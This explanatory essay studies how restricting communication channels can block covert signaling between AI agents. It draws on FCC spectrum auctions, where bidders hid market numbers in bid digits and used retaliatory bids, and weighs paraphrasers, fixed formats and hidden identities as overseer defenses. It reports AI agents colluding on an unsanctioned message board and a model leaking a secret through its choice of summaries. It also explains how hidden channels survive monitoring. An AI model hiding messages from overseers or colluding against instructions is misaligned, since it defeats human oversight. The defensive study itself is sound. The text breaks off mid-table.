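# Restricting communication channels to block covert signaling between AI agents

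## What is covert signaling, and why compare AI agents with bidders?

Covert signaling means passing information through messages that appear to concern something else. It has become a practical question with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks for a person or a company, often by writing to one another. People who run a group of agents usually want some check on what the agents write, so an overseer (a person or another program) watches the messages and may alter or block them. But two agents can exchange only approved messages and still use them to agree on something the overseer would forbid, such as sharing a client's secret or not competing on price. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) set up a small case in which a sender chose among four faithful summaries of one public report. The sender's choices came to reveal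 to a second model a secret that the sender had instructions to keep.

Agents have also set up their own communication channels. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. An operator who finds such a board can shut it down. Approved messages are harder to restrict because the agents need them to do their job.

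### A bill and two prisoners

The problem is older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer on a shared computer who gives private data to a program, the service, that somebody else owns. The service needs the data to do its work but must not pass them to its owner. Lampson called enforcing this the confinement problem, and he listed ways it could fail. The service might write the data to a file for the owner to collect later, or send the owner a message, but the operating system can block both. The bill is harder to block because the owner has to receive a copy, and the service can encode something from the customer's data in the exact amount. For example, it could choose between charging $204.17 and $204.61, and neither amount would look more suspicious than the other.

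Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that getting to zero would take stronger measures. His stronger measure was to let the customer work out the bill from a published price list, with the service free only to take the job or refuse it, much as a purchase order works between firms. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, restated the story for AI agents and pointed out where this remedy gives out. If only the service can calculate the charge, the customer can check that it is roughly plausible and no more. What the customer then has left is a ceiling on the leak: the most that one bill can carry, times the number of bills. (Even a low ceiling may be little comfort if the agents spend it on the single most damaging fact.)

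Official US usage of "covert" is now broader than Lampson's. He classed the bill under "legitimate channels" and reserved "covert" for things not meant to carry information at all, such as the load a program puts on a machine, which another program can notice as a slowdown. The glossary of NIST, the federal standards institute, defines a *covert channel* as any unintended or unauthorized channel that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. That definition covers both the exact amount of a bill and an agent's choice between two acceptable sentences. Because both parties stay within their access rights, a list of permissions will not catch them.

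In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories used a story to describe a related problem. Two accomplices in distant cells want to plan an escape, and the warden's messengers carry their letters. The warden allows the letters partly because he hopes to slip in a forgery, but only if he can read all of them. The prisoners accept this, but want proof in return that each letter really comes from the other. They then have to convey the plan in letters that look harmless. This is steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one so that an observer does not suspect it is there. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) explain in *On The Limits of Steganography* that cryptography conceals the content of a message, while steganography conceals its existence. Encryption alone would not help the prisoners, because the warden would put them both in solitary confinement if he saw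 a letter in cipher.

According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles without revealing their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might hide the location in the permitted data.

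*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes covert signaling in its simplest form. Each message has two coded versions that decode to the same correct text. The warden decodes the one that is sent, finds only the agreed text, and correctly concludes that the text hides nothing. But the recipient also notes which version was sent, and so learns the answer to one yes-or-no question. The extra information is in the choice of version, so reading either version more closely won't reveal it.

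### How much a choice can carry

One can calculate the size of such a leak. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured information by the logarithm of the number of messages a sender can choose from, so that two identical channels have twice the capacity of one. With base 2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

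Suppose an agent has to report that it has finished a task and can choose among eight equally suitable sentences. If it and its partner number the sentences in binary from 000 to 111, each report can carry up to 3 bits (log₂ 8 = 3) on top of its ordinary meaning, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions. Twenty such reports could carry up to 60 bits. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, a choice among four summaries can carry 2 bits, exactly enough to identify one of four secret values.

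Capacity is the most information, in bits, that a channel can carry reliably per message. Less gets through if the partner does not know the numbering, if three of the eight sentences would strike the overseer as odd, or if something disturbs the messages on the way. Shannon gave the example of a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second over a line that flips one in a hundred. The line carries 919 bits a second, not 990, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. If what arrives has nothing to do with what the sender chose, the line carries no information, even though about half the digits will still match by luck.

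Shannon also proved that, with suitable coding, a sender can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below the channel's capacity. An overseer who scrambles messages a little therefore slows two patient agents down without stopping them. To stop them, the overseer must make what arrives independent of what the sender chooses.

In *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, Tailor (2026) applies the same count to AI agents. If the rules leave an agent M equally valid ways to proceed, and nothing fixes which one it takes, its choice can carry log₂ M bits. Such choices can arise in wording, and Tailor also lists the data attached to a message, the details an agent fills in when it calls a software tool, the timing, and the choice among plans that would all get the job done.

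### Reading, rewriting and four restrictions

Simmons's warden could read the letters or tamper with them, and the two powers call for different defenses. Anderson and Petitcolas call an opponent who only observes passive, and one who modifies the messages active. In one of their examples, a postal censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The change would not have mattered to an honest correspondent, so the reply revealed that the exact word was important.

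A hidden message must look ordinary to get past an overseer who only reads messages. If the overseer rewrites them, the hidden message must survive the rewriting, which is much harder. A reader would find nothing wrong with any of the agent's eight sentences, but a rewriter who turns them all into the same ninth sentence removes the 3 bits. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. Its passive monitors read messages and, in some versions, the agents' internal states, while its active monitors can also insert their own messages or change those states.

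An overseer who is willing to interfere has four main restrictions to choose from:

- Rewording. A paraphraser, a model that rewrites each message in new words before the recipient sees it, weakens the link between the words the sender chose and the words that arrive.
- Fixed formats. A rule that limits output to set fields and a set list of values leaves the sender fewer alternatives to choose among.
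- Limits on volume or timing. Fewer messages mean fewer bits in total, and a fixed schedule takes away the choice of when to send.
- Hidden identities. The message goes through untouched, but the recipient does not learn who sent it, and so cannot easily tell whose offer to accept or whom to punish for breaking a bargain.

### Why auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, has auctioned licenses to use radio frequencies since 1994. In its simultaneous ascending auction, all the licenses are on sale at once, and bidding proceeds in rounds until a round passes with no new bid on any license. Bidders were in something like the prisoners' position. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) notes that FCC rules forbade firms that had applied for the same markets from discussing their bidding strategy.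 But the auction could not run without bids, and in the early auctions the FCC showed every bid to every rival. Bids were therefore permitted messages that could carry more than a price, and some firms sent code bids, whose last digits named a market, to tell a rival where to stop bidding.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, use an example with two bidders and two identical items to show why the bidders had a motive to split the items rather than compete for both. Each bidder values the second item as much as the first, and knows only that the rival's value per item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If a bidder with a value of 60 and its rival each settle for one item at the start, the auction ends at a price of zero and the bidder gains 60. If the bidder competes for both items instead, it wins them with probability 0.6, paying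 an average of 30 for each, so its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 × (60 − 30) = 36. Sharing also gives the higher expected gain at every other value below 100.

Bidders don't need to signal when there are two identical items, because there is only one way to share them. But the FCC was selling hundreds of different licenses to firms with different budgets and holdings. Cramton and Schwartz think some bidders turned to signaling because they had reason to divide the market, but these differences left no obvious way to do it.

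AI agents can have a similar motive. In Motwani and colleagues' model, an agent's score is g + h, where g is how well it does on its main goal and h is how well it keeps to the conditions attached. Suppose collusion raises g but lowers h if the overseer detects it. An agent that colludes secretly then gets the higher g without losing any h, so it scores better than it would by working honestly or colluding openly. An agent can have this motive without any wish to deceive, because its score fails to capture what the operator wanted.

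Auctions also have a history of defenses against signaling, which is rare in this field. The FCC changed its rules while continuing to sell licenses in the same basic format. From its sixteenth auction it used click-box bidding, in which bidders choose from a short menu of amounts instead of typing their own. In its 700 MHz auction of 2008 it introduced anonymous bidding, withholding bidders' identities until the auction ended. These rules closely resemble fixed formats and hidden identities for AI agents. Auctions also leave a record of bids to study. Bajari and Yeo report roughly 30,000 bids in a single auction that ran from December 1995 to May 1996. The amount and bidder's name were public for each, so economists could later search the bids for signals.

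Bajari and Yeo warn that the licenses on offer and the wireless industry changed along with the rules, so the record is not an experiment. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on the matter, say that their evidence is circumstantial and that the apparent signals may be coincidence. They make no claim about what the bidders intended.

### Where the comparison is weak

Agents write prose, which has far more possible variations than the numbers in a bid. If the last three digits of a bid are free, it has 1,000 possible endings, which can carry a little under 10 bits. Nobody can list all the acceptable ways to write a progress report, or all the acceptable plans it might describe, so a menu that works for prices may have no workable equivalent for an agent's ordinary messages. Rewording is practical for prose but not for a bid of $2 million, so evidence on paraphrasers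 has to come from experiments on language models rather than from FCC auctions.

Bidders were also few and subject to the law. Between 87 and 255 qualified for each of the four large auctions that Bajari and Yeo studied. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998) announced suits and proposed settlements with Mercury PCS II, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding over the use of coded bids to reach agreements with rivals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1999) closed the case against 21st Century Bidding by consent, without a trial or any admission. The suits came after the 1996–97 auction in which Cramton and Schwartz found the code bids, and before the later auctions in which Bajari and Yeo looked for a change. If signaling declined, fear of prosecution may therefore explain part of a decline that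 would otherwise be attributed to the new rules. An AI agent does not fear prosecution itself, though the company that runs it might.

Rival bidders needed a code that the other side could work out, and they used the FCC's published market numbers. Two AI agents may be copies of the same model, with the same training and much the same sense of what is obvious. Motwani and colleagues point out that a hidden channel requires both sides to settle on a set of possible messages and a way to encode and decode them, and that shared knowledge can replace negotiation. Copies may therefore skip the negotiation, which is when an overseer would have the best chance of noticing something. On this point, as on liability, bidders had the harder task, so a rule that failed to stop them will probably fail with agents too, and even one that worked may not be enough.

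## How did bidders send messages through their bids?

The best-documented signaling took place in an auction that the FCC held from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC had divided the country into 493 markets and offered three licenses in each, one on each of the frequency blocks D, E and F, for a total of 1,479. The 153 registered bidders placed 23,157 bids over 276 rounds. Any of them could bid on the D and E blocks, but only smaller firms could bid on the F block, where many got a discount and could pay in installments.

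### Rules that left room for messages

In each round, bidders sent in bids by computer or telephone. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998), the FCC published the name of each company that had bid on a license, along with the amount and time of its bid. Bidders could then withdraw their high bids, subject to a penalty, and the FCC published the withdrawals too. This openness was useful because the wireless technology was new, and a bidder who was unsure what a license was worth could learn from its rivals' bids.

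The FCC's *Auction of Broadband Personal Communications Service (D, E and F Blocks)* (1996) set no minimum opening bid for licenses. After the first bid, each new bid had to be higher by an increment, usually 5% to 15%, and the FCC rounded the new minimum to the nearest thousand dollars if it was $10,000 or more. Bidders could offer any whole number of dollars above that minimum. On a bid of several hundred thousand dollars, the last three digits added almost nothing to the price, but they could identify any of the 493 markets. Identifying a market takes about 8.9 bits (log₂ 493), and three free digits can carry about 10.

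Under another rule, every license stayed open until the whole auction ended, so a firm could still lose one it had held unopposed for a hundred rounds. An activity rule was meant to stop bidders from sitting back and watching. Each bidder's down payment capped how much it could bid for, and a bidder that was not active on a set share of that amount (60% at first, 98% by the last stage) lost some of its right to bid. Firms therefore sometimes bid on licenses they did not want, just to stay eligible. Because an odd bid could have this innocent explanation, a signaling bid had some cover, but the rival might not understand the signal.

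### USWest against McLeod

Cramton and Schwartz use a contest over Rochester, Minnesota (market number 378), to show how bidders got around that difficulty. USWest and McLeod kept outbidding each other for Rochester's D-block license. McLeod also held the E-block licenses for Waterloo and Marshalltown in Iowa, where nobody had bid against it since round 24.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
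|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 52 | McLeod $689,000 | | |
| 55 | USWest $723,000 | | |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | USWest $875,000 | USWest $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest $1,059,000 | | USWest $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

In round 59 USWest retook Rochester and, in the same round, bid $313,378 on Waterloo. The last three digits named the market that the quarrel was about. McLeod took Waterloo back in the next round, but had to bid $58,000 more than before to do it. It evidently wasn't persuaded yet, because it bid on Rochester again in round 62. USWest answered in round 64 with another bid on Rochester and $62,378 on Marshalltown. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for $13,000 more than its old bid and never bid on Rochester again. (The table leaves out some of the pressure, since USWest also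 went after McLeod's licenses in Cedar Rapids, Davenport and Iowa City.)

Klemperer (2002) points out in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that the punishing bids cost USWest nothing, because McLeod outbid it on the Iowa licenses afterwards. USWest did take a risk, because if McLeod had let Waterloo go, USWest would have been left with a license it had shown no interest in. A bidder who wants to punish a rival therefore has to pick a license the rival is sure to win back. Cramton and Schwartz add that the best targets are cheap licenses that nobody else is bidding on, because the rival would otherwise have paid very little for them.

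### Codes that anyone could read

These codes were not secret. Klemperer notes that most bids in the auction were in exact thousands of dollars, so an ending like 378 stood out. High Plains Wireless, a bidder that had received another firm's codes, reported them to the FCC, as it noted in a comment that the Department of Justice later answered. Unlike the prisoners' letters, code bids did not have to look innocent. The sender only needed the rival to understand the code, and the bid was valid even if the FCC understood it too.

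Unusual endings were not always codes, though. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature, and in earlier auctions GTE had used the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad. Cramton and Schwartz found 1,551 bids ending in 1. They ignored these because they thought the bidders were trying to beat a rival's round number by a dollar and had no interest in market 001, Aberdeen, South Dakota. Flagging every unusual ending would have produced many false alarms.

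Mercury used its codes to threaten retaliation before carrying it out. Mercury and High Plains both wanted the F-block license for Lubbock, Texas (market 264), and High Plains had held the license for nearby Amarillo (market 013) since round 68. In round 117, Mercury placed a bid on Lubbock that ended in 013. According to the Department of Justice, this was a warning that Mercury would start bidding on Amarillo unless High Plains left Lubbock. High Plains kept bidding on Lubbock, so in round 121 Mercury placed a bid on Amarillo that ended in 264. High Plains stopped bidding on Lubbock in round 128, and Mercury then stopped bidding on Amarillo.

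Mercury could not have given its first warning without the digits, because a plain bid on Lubbock would have looked like any other bid there. The code let Mercury threaten High Plains before doing it any harm.

Omnipoint combined its codes with bid withdrawals. Withdrawals were useful for correcting honest mistakes, and Bajari and Yeo mention that several bidders had typed an extra zero and bid ten times what they meant to. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) describes how Omnipoint used them in a contest with NextWave over Toledo, Ohio, which was market 444. In round 170, Omnipoint bid $513,444 on Lancaster and $67,444 on Salisbury, both of which NextWave then held, and withdrew both bids before the round ended. Cramton and Schwartz explain that a withdrawn bid gets a rival's attention without raising the price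 the rival has to pay. In round 171, Omnipoint bid on both again, $1,000 lower on each, and NextWave outbid it. After that, neither firm bid on any of the three licenses. Omnipoint kept Toledo, although according to the Department NextWave had been willing to pay more for it.

### Retaliation without a code

NorthCoast got a similar result without any code. It was competing with NextWave for the F-block license for Canton, Ohio, and by round 160 NextWave had the high bid at $861,000. In round 161, instead of raising its bid on Canton, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held since round 56. The 011 was only NorthCoast's signature. NextWave retook Harrisburg with a bid of $1,473,000, $256,000 more than its earlier bid. NorthCoast then bid $947,011 on Canton, and NextWave conceded the license.

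NextWave could work out the message from what the FCC published. It knew that the firm bidding on Harrisburg was the one it had just outbid in Canton, and the timing connected the two. Three digits can identify one market out of 493, but a rival that already knows which licenses are in dispute needs less information. If the two firms are competing for only four licenses, 2 bits are enough to identify one, and if they are competing for only one, no digits are needed.

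A bidder can also propose a deal without punishing anyone. Klemperer describes a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of spectrum in which each new bid had to be at least 10% above the last and only two bidders were credible. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. A 10% increase on 18.18 million is almost exactly 20 million. T-Mobil took this as an offer to let it have blocks 1 to 5 at the price Mannesmann was paying for the others. It bid 20 million on blocks 1 to 5 and did not bid on the others, and the auction ended after two rounds. One of T-Mobil's managers said afterwards that there had been no agreement, but that T-Mobil had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

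### How often did it work?

A few good stories don't show how common signaling was, so Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids. It treated every bid as a possible retaliation and kept those that met three conditions:

- The bidder had not bid in that market for ten rounds, so it did not seem to want the license.
- The rival it displaced had outbid it on some other license in the previous two rounds, so it had a motive.
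- It had itself bid on that other license within two rounds of the suspected retaliation, so the rival could tell what it wanted.

The program returned 1,397 bids for rounds 10 to 40. Cramton and Schwartz set these aside, reasoning that few contested markets were settled so early, and searched that period only for code bids. They checked the 559 candidates from round 40 on by hand and identified 37 bouts of retaliation, each of which could last several rounds and involve several markets. Six bidders started 32 of these bouts: Mercury and Omnipoint with eight each, NorthCoast with five, AT&T and USWest with four each, and 21st Century with three.

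A bout counted as successful if the signaling bidder placed the winning bid on the license it wanted within five rounds of retaliating. By that measure, 12 of the 23 bouts with code bids succeeded (52%), as did 7 of the 14 without them (50%), which would suggest that the digits made no difference.

But the numbers are far too small to establish that. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with a true difference of 30 percentage points in either direction. The two groups were also selected differently. Cramton and Schwartz looked for code bids throughout the auction, and their list includes four coded bouts from before round 40, all of which count as failures. In one of these, AT&T used a code in round 20 to drive Powertel out of Birmingham, Alabama, but apparently did not place the winning bid there soon enough to count as a success. Without those four, codes succeeded 12 times out of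 19, or 63%.

The hand checks skewed the comparison the other way. If a single bid without a code made the rival back down at once, and the bidder had shown some earlier interest in that market, Cramton and Schwartz excluded it as a coincidence. They did not apply this test to bids that contained a relevant market number. The uncoded group therefore lost some of its quickest successes, which they describe as possibly the most serious omission in their method. They also excluded one-off punishments that failed and had no follow-up, which makes retaliation in general look more effective than it was. Many of these decisions were subjective, as they acknowledge, and another reviewer could have produced a different list from the same 559 candidates.

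Another problem is that most firms stuck to one technique. Mercury and Omnipoint account for 14 of the 23 coded bouts, while NorthCoast never used a code and had four of the seven uncoded successes. Comparing coded with uncoded bouts therefore largely means comparing Mercury and Omnipoint with NorthCoast, which may simply have chosen its fights better.

So it remains unclear how much the digits helped. They probably mattered most when two firms were competing in many places at once, because a rival might not have been able to tell what an uncoded bid meant. Cramton and Schwartz could not tell either, so they excluded uncoded bids in those cases. But firms could clearly win licenses by retaliation alone. AT&T stopped using codes after Birmingham and retaliated without them. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that a company of its size had too much to lose by attracting the FCC's attention.

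Closing the most visible covert channel may leave others open. The FCC's click-box bidding stopped bidders from sending messages in the digits of their bids, but Cramton and Schwartz warned that retaliating bids could serve much the same purpose. Similarly, an AI agent limited to fixed wording may still be able to signal by choosing which task it interferes with, and when.

### What did it cost?

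Cramton and Schwartz first tried to measure the loss license by license. They took the 473 markets where nobody had won a license through retaliation and estimated how prices there depended on factors like the number of early bidders, population density and growth, and the price of the market's C-block license in an earlier auction. They used these estimates to predict what the licenses won through signaling would have sold for without it. The predictions exceeded the actual prices by a total of $17.5 million, or by $12.3 million with a method that allows for D- and E-block prices and F-block prices affecting each other. Both estimates are less than 1% of the more than $2 billion the auction raised.

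They also made a cruder estimate by supposing that bidding on each of these licenses would have continued for a few more increments of 10%. Two more increments give a loss of $6.3 million, and six give $23.3 million. They weighed this loss against a gain of $5.5 million, because rivals such as McLeod had to pay more to get their licenses back.

These totals are small partly because all the licenses won through signaling sold for only about $30 million together, so no plausible discount on them could have made much difference to an auction of this size. A shortfall of $12 million to $18 million is large relative to that $30 million, but it depends heavily on one license, the D block in Seattle. AT&T won that license after retaliating against a rival, and it accounts for more than half of the losses on licenses that sold below the prediction.

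The Lubbock contest suggests how much money could be at stake in a single case. Mercury won the F-block license there for $2.33 million before its discount, and High Plains later bought the E-block license for $2.38 million with no discount. Cramton and Schwartz estimate that the discount and easy credit made $2 on the F block equivalent to about $1 on the other blocks. High Plains might therefore have bid up to $4.76 million for the F-block license it gave up, about twice Mercury's bid, though the price would have reached that level only if Mercury had also kept bidding.

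A more basic problem with looking for losses on these licenses is selection bias. Firms retaliated when a rival was already driving up the price, so the licenses won this way were more fiercely contested than most. The price of Rochester had risen from $689,000 to $1,059,000 by the time McLeod gave up, and a comparison with less contested markets would make it look as though signaling had done nothing to hold the price down. On the F block, some of Cramton and Schwartz's regressions even show higher prices for licenses won through retaliation than for similar licenses elsewhere, but this does not mean that retaliation raises the price of the license the bidder wants.

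The method also misses threats that nobody had to carry out. Suppose a firm sees what happened to McLeod and decides not to bid against USWest. USWest gets its license cheaply, and there is no retaliating bid for a program to find. Cramton and Schwartz compare this to a group of companies that keep prices high by threatening a price war. Prices are low during the war, but the threat of one helps keep them high the rest of the time. If that is right, the 37 bouts are mostly cases in which the threat failed to deter a rival, and their number is little evidence of how often it succeeded. An overseer who judged collusion among AI agents by the number of signals it caught could underestimate it for the same reason.

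Cramton and Schwartz compared bidders instead of licenses. The six firms that signaled regularly won 476 licenses, covering about 40% of the spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid $2.52 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F block, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid nearly the same, $1.67 and $1.65.

Some of the gap on D and E is unrelated to signaling. Sprint, which did not signal, paid $6.16 per person and raised the average for the non-signaling bidders. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimate that signaling bidders paid $3.06 per person on the D and E blocks, while the others paid $4.41. On the F block, the figures are $1.23 and $1.47. By these estimates, signaling bidders paid 31% less than the others on D and E and 16% less on F. Cramton and Schwartz report discounts of about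 36% and 18% because they divide by the midpoint between the two prices.

Either way, the discounts are much larger than one would expect from the license-by-license losses, and they apply to a large part of the auction. Cramton and Schwartz think signaling probably worked mainly by discouraging competition on licenses where no retaliation took place, which would make the two findings compatible. But there were only six firms, and AT&T alone won 223 of their 476 licenses. These firms may also have been better at finding bargains, or more willing to switch to a cheaper market when a price rose, and so would have paid less even without signaling.

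In *Collusive Bidding*, a set of slides on the same auction, Cramton and Schwartz test whether rivals were holding back. The D and E licenses in a market were close to identical, so a bidder should normally choose the cheaper one. When the other license cost 25% more, rivals still chose it 18% of the time if a small bidder held the cheaper one, and 31% of the time if AT&T did. They were apparently willing to pay extra to avoid bidding against AT&T. Fear of retaliation would explain that, but so would a belief that AT&T had the money to outbid them.

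## What did limiting bids to a menu change?

From Auction 16 on, click-box bidding replaced typed bids with a short menu of amounts. Bajari and Yeo attribute the change to typing errors and code bids. Marshall and Marx explain in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that the auction's designers did not expect codes because they were not thinking about collusion. They saw no problem in letting bidders choose the last three digits freely, since those digits hardly matter to an honest bidder offering hundreds of millions of dollars. By the same reasoning, removing that choice hardly affected honest bidders.

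The lowest amount on the menu is the standing high bid plus the minimum increment. The software multiplies that amount by 1.1, 1.2 and so on to get the others, and rounds the results. If the high bid is $1 million and the increment is 5%, a menu of nine amounts starts with $1,050,000, $1,155,000 and $1,260,000 and ends with $1,890,000. Bidders had nine amounts per license in Auction 35, which ran from December 2000 to January 2001, and in the AWS-1 auction of 2006. In the 700 MHz auction of 2008, they had one to three.

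### What the menu closed and what it left open

The effect on capacity is easy to calculate, using the auction of 1996–97 as the example.

| What the bidder chooses | Options | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Last three digits of a typed bid | 1,000 | 9.97 |
| One amount from a menu of nine | 9 | 3.17 |
| One amount from a menu of three | 3 | 1.58 |
| The only amount on offer | 1 | 0 |
| Which of 1,479 licenses to bid on | 1,479 | 10.53 |

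Bidders could use three freely chosen digits to identify any of the 493 markets, which they can't do with one choice from a menu of nine. But the menu limits each bid separately, so they could still identify any market with three bids, which allow 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations.

Such a code would be expensive, though. The last three digits of a typed bid could add at most $999. On a menu whose lowest amount is $500,000, the next amount up costs another $50,000, and a bidder who used all nine amounts equally often would offer 40% more than the minimum on average. The bidder would pay only if nobody outbid it, but that is a real risk on a license it does not want. A menu therefore reduces the number of possible messages and makes them more expensive to send.

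The main remaining gap is the choice of license (bottom row of the table). It carries slightly more information than the three digits did, and a bidder who picks two licenses in the same round can choose from about 1.09 million pairs, or 20 bits. The FCC could not limit this choice to a short menu, because the auction is meant to find out who wants which license.

Bidders seem to have kept using retaliatory bids under the menu. Bajari and Yeo describe a contest in AWS-1, where the menu was in force. T-Mobile had held the high bid on a license for Hawaii since round 55, and Cavalier Wireless had held one for Columbia, Missouri, since round 62. After Cavalier bid on Hawaii, T-Mobile took Hawaii back in round 117 and, in the same round, bid on Columbia for the only time in the auction. Cavalier recovered Columbia in round 118 and never bid on Hawaii again. USWest had used the same maneuver against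 McLeod, but had also put a signal in the digits of its bids.

### Four auctions compared

To see whether behavior changed more generally, Bajari and Yeo compared one large auction from before the menu, the C block auction of 1995–96, with three from after it. They counted how many bids were above the minimum and how many were more than 5% above it, which they call jump bids. They also counted how often a bidder raised its own high bid, which makes little sense for a firm that just wants the license cheaply.

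| | C block | Auction 35 | AWS-1 | 700 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts on the menu | no menu | 9 | 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Bids placed | 27,763 | 19,798 | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Above the minimum | 48.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| More than 5% above the minimum | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Raising one's own high bid | 2.04% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

Most of the fall from 48.7% to 1.1% is an automatic result of the menu. In the C block, 12,334 bids, or 44.4% of the total, were above the minimum by 5% or less. Bidders can hardly place such a bid on a menu where the second amount is 10% above the first, and in Auction 35 only 20 of them did. The near disappearance of these bids accounts for about 44 of the 48 percentage points of the fall. Some of them may have been codes, but many were probably harmless, like the bids in the 1996–97 auction that beat a rival's round number by one dollar. Bajari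 and Yeo's counts do not separate coded bids from harmless ones.

An overseer who restricted AI agents to a fixed list of values would see the same automatic drop in odd-looking messages. The drop would prove that the restriction was filtering messages, but it would not be evidence that the agents had stopped coordinating.

Jump bids are more informative, because a menu of nine still permits large jumps. They also matter because a jump can scare off rivals by signaling how much the bidder values the item, according to a theoretical result by Christopher Avery that Bajari and Yeo cite. The share of jump bids fell by about three quarters between the C block and Auction 35. Part of this drop was still automatic, since the menu also ruled out jumps of between 5% and 10% and the very largest ones. The 700 MHz figure is the lowest but the least informative, because a bidder offered only one amount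 cannot jump.

Auction 35 is the best of the three to compare with the C block because it sold similar licenses. It resold C and F block licenses that earlier winners, including the bankrupt NextWave, had lost or returned. But the bidders were different. The C block was open only to firms with revenues below $40 million in the preceding three years, and 255 qualified. Auction 35 had 87 bidders, and the largest winner was Verizon Wireless.

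The C block also had no minimum opening bids. When prices start at zero, an honest bidder may jump to reach realistic prices sooner. From Auction 16 on, the FCC also restricted bid withdrawals, so the menu was not the only new obstacle to signaling. These causes can't be separated with only one auction on one side of the change and three on the other.

No menu stops a firm from raising its own bid, so the bottom row of the table is a useful check. Firms did this less often in Auction 35 and AWS-1, which suggests that something besides the menu had changed. They did it more often again in the 700 MHz auction, which had the tightest rules of the four. Bajari and Yeo do not explain the increase.

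### Did bidders become more straightforward?

Bajari and Yeo also tested whether firms bid *straightforwardly*, a test that does not depend on the size of bids. A firm bids straightforwardly if, in each round, it places the minimum bid on the further licenses it would want if the auction ended then. Outsiders don't know what a firm wants, but its changes of mind give some evidence.

Suppose a firm bids $5 million on Denver when it could have bid $5.5 million on Phoenix, and in the next round it switches to Phoenix. If Denver now costs $6 million and Phoenix $5.8 million, the switch makes sense, because Phoenix has become cheaper relative to Denver. But if Denver costs $5.2 million and Phoenix $6 million, the switch doesn't make sense, because the firm passed up Phoenix when it cost $0.5 million more than Denver and took it when it cost $0.8 million more.

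The logic works for whole sets of licenses. If a firm first chose set A over set B, it must have thought that B's extra value was no more than B's extra price at the time. If it now chooses B, it must think that the extra value is at least as much as the extra price today. Both can be true only if B's extra price has not risen, which an economist can check from the bids alone. For each round, Bajari and Yeo calculated what share of the firms that changed their set of licenses passed this test.

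In the C block, the share was well below 100% in almost every round before round 93, about halfway through the auction. In the 700 MHz auction, it was 100% in most rounds after round 33. Auction 35 and AWS-1 were in between. Bajari and Yeo cautiously favor the interpretation that bidding became less collusive as the rules became stricter.

This is weak evidence, because the test detects retaliation poorly. Suppose a firm punishes a rival by keeping all its other bids and adding one on a quiet license, the usual target. The price of that license has not moved since the previous round, so the extra price of the larger set is the same in both rounds and the change passes the test. If the rival then takes the license back at a higher price and the firm drops it, that change passes too.

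But honest firms can fail the test, because it assumes that licenses are substitutes and that nobody runs out of money. A firm that wants two neighboring areas only as a pair, or has hit its budget, may switch in ways that look inconsistent. A firm may also do so if it is "parking", which means bidding on licenses it does not want to stay eligible while it hides its real targets. David Salant, a former consultant to GTE, documented GTE doing this in an earlier auction.

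Higher opening prices may also explain the trend, because they make parking riskier when the firm may end up owning what it parked on. Minimum opening bids totaled zero in the C block, 2.6% of final prices in Auction 35, 8.4% in AWS-1 and 10.4% in the 700 MHz auction. These increases fit the trend at least as well as the menu does. Bajari and Yeo add that bidders may have found subtler ways to collude, or that there may have been no collusion in any of the four auctions and the tests are inadequate.

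### Would a menu have stopped Mannesmann?

Mannesmann's opening bids in Germany in 1999 are a good case to try a menu on, because the message was in two prices set one minimum raise apart and not in any odd digits. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, who had advised one of the bidders, give the amounts for whole blocks, each of which was a pair of frequencies, so most are double the prices per megahertz that Klemperer gives:

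| | Blocks 1–5 | Blocks 6–9 | Block 10 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum bid per paired megahertz | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Round 1, Mannesmann | 36.36 million | 40 million | 56 million |
| Round 2, T-Mobil | 40.01 million | no bid | no bid |

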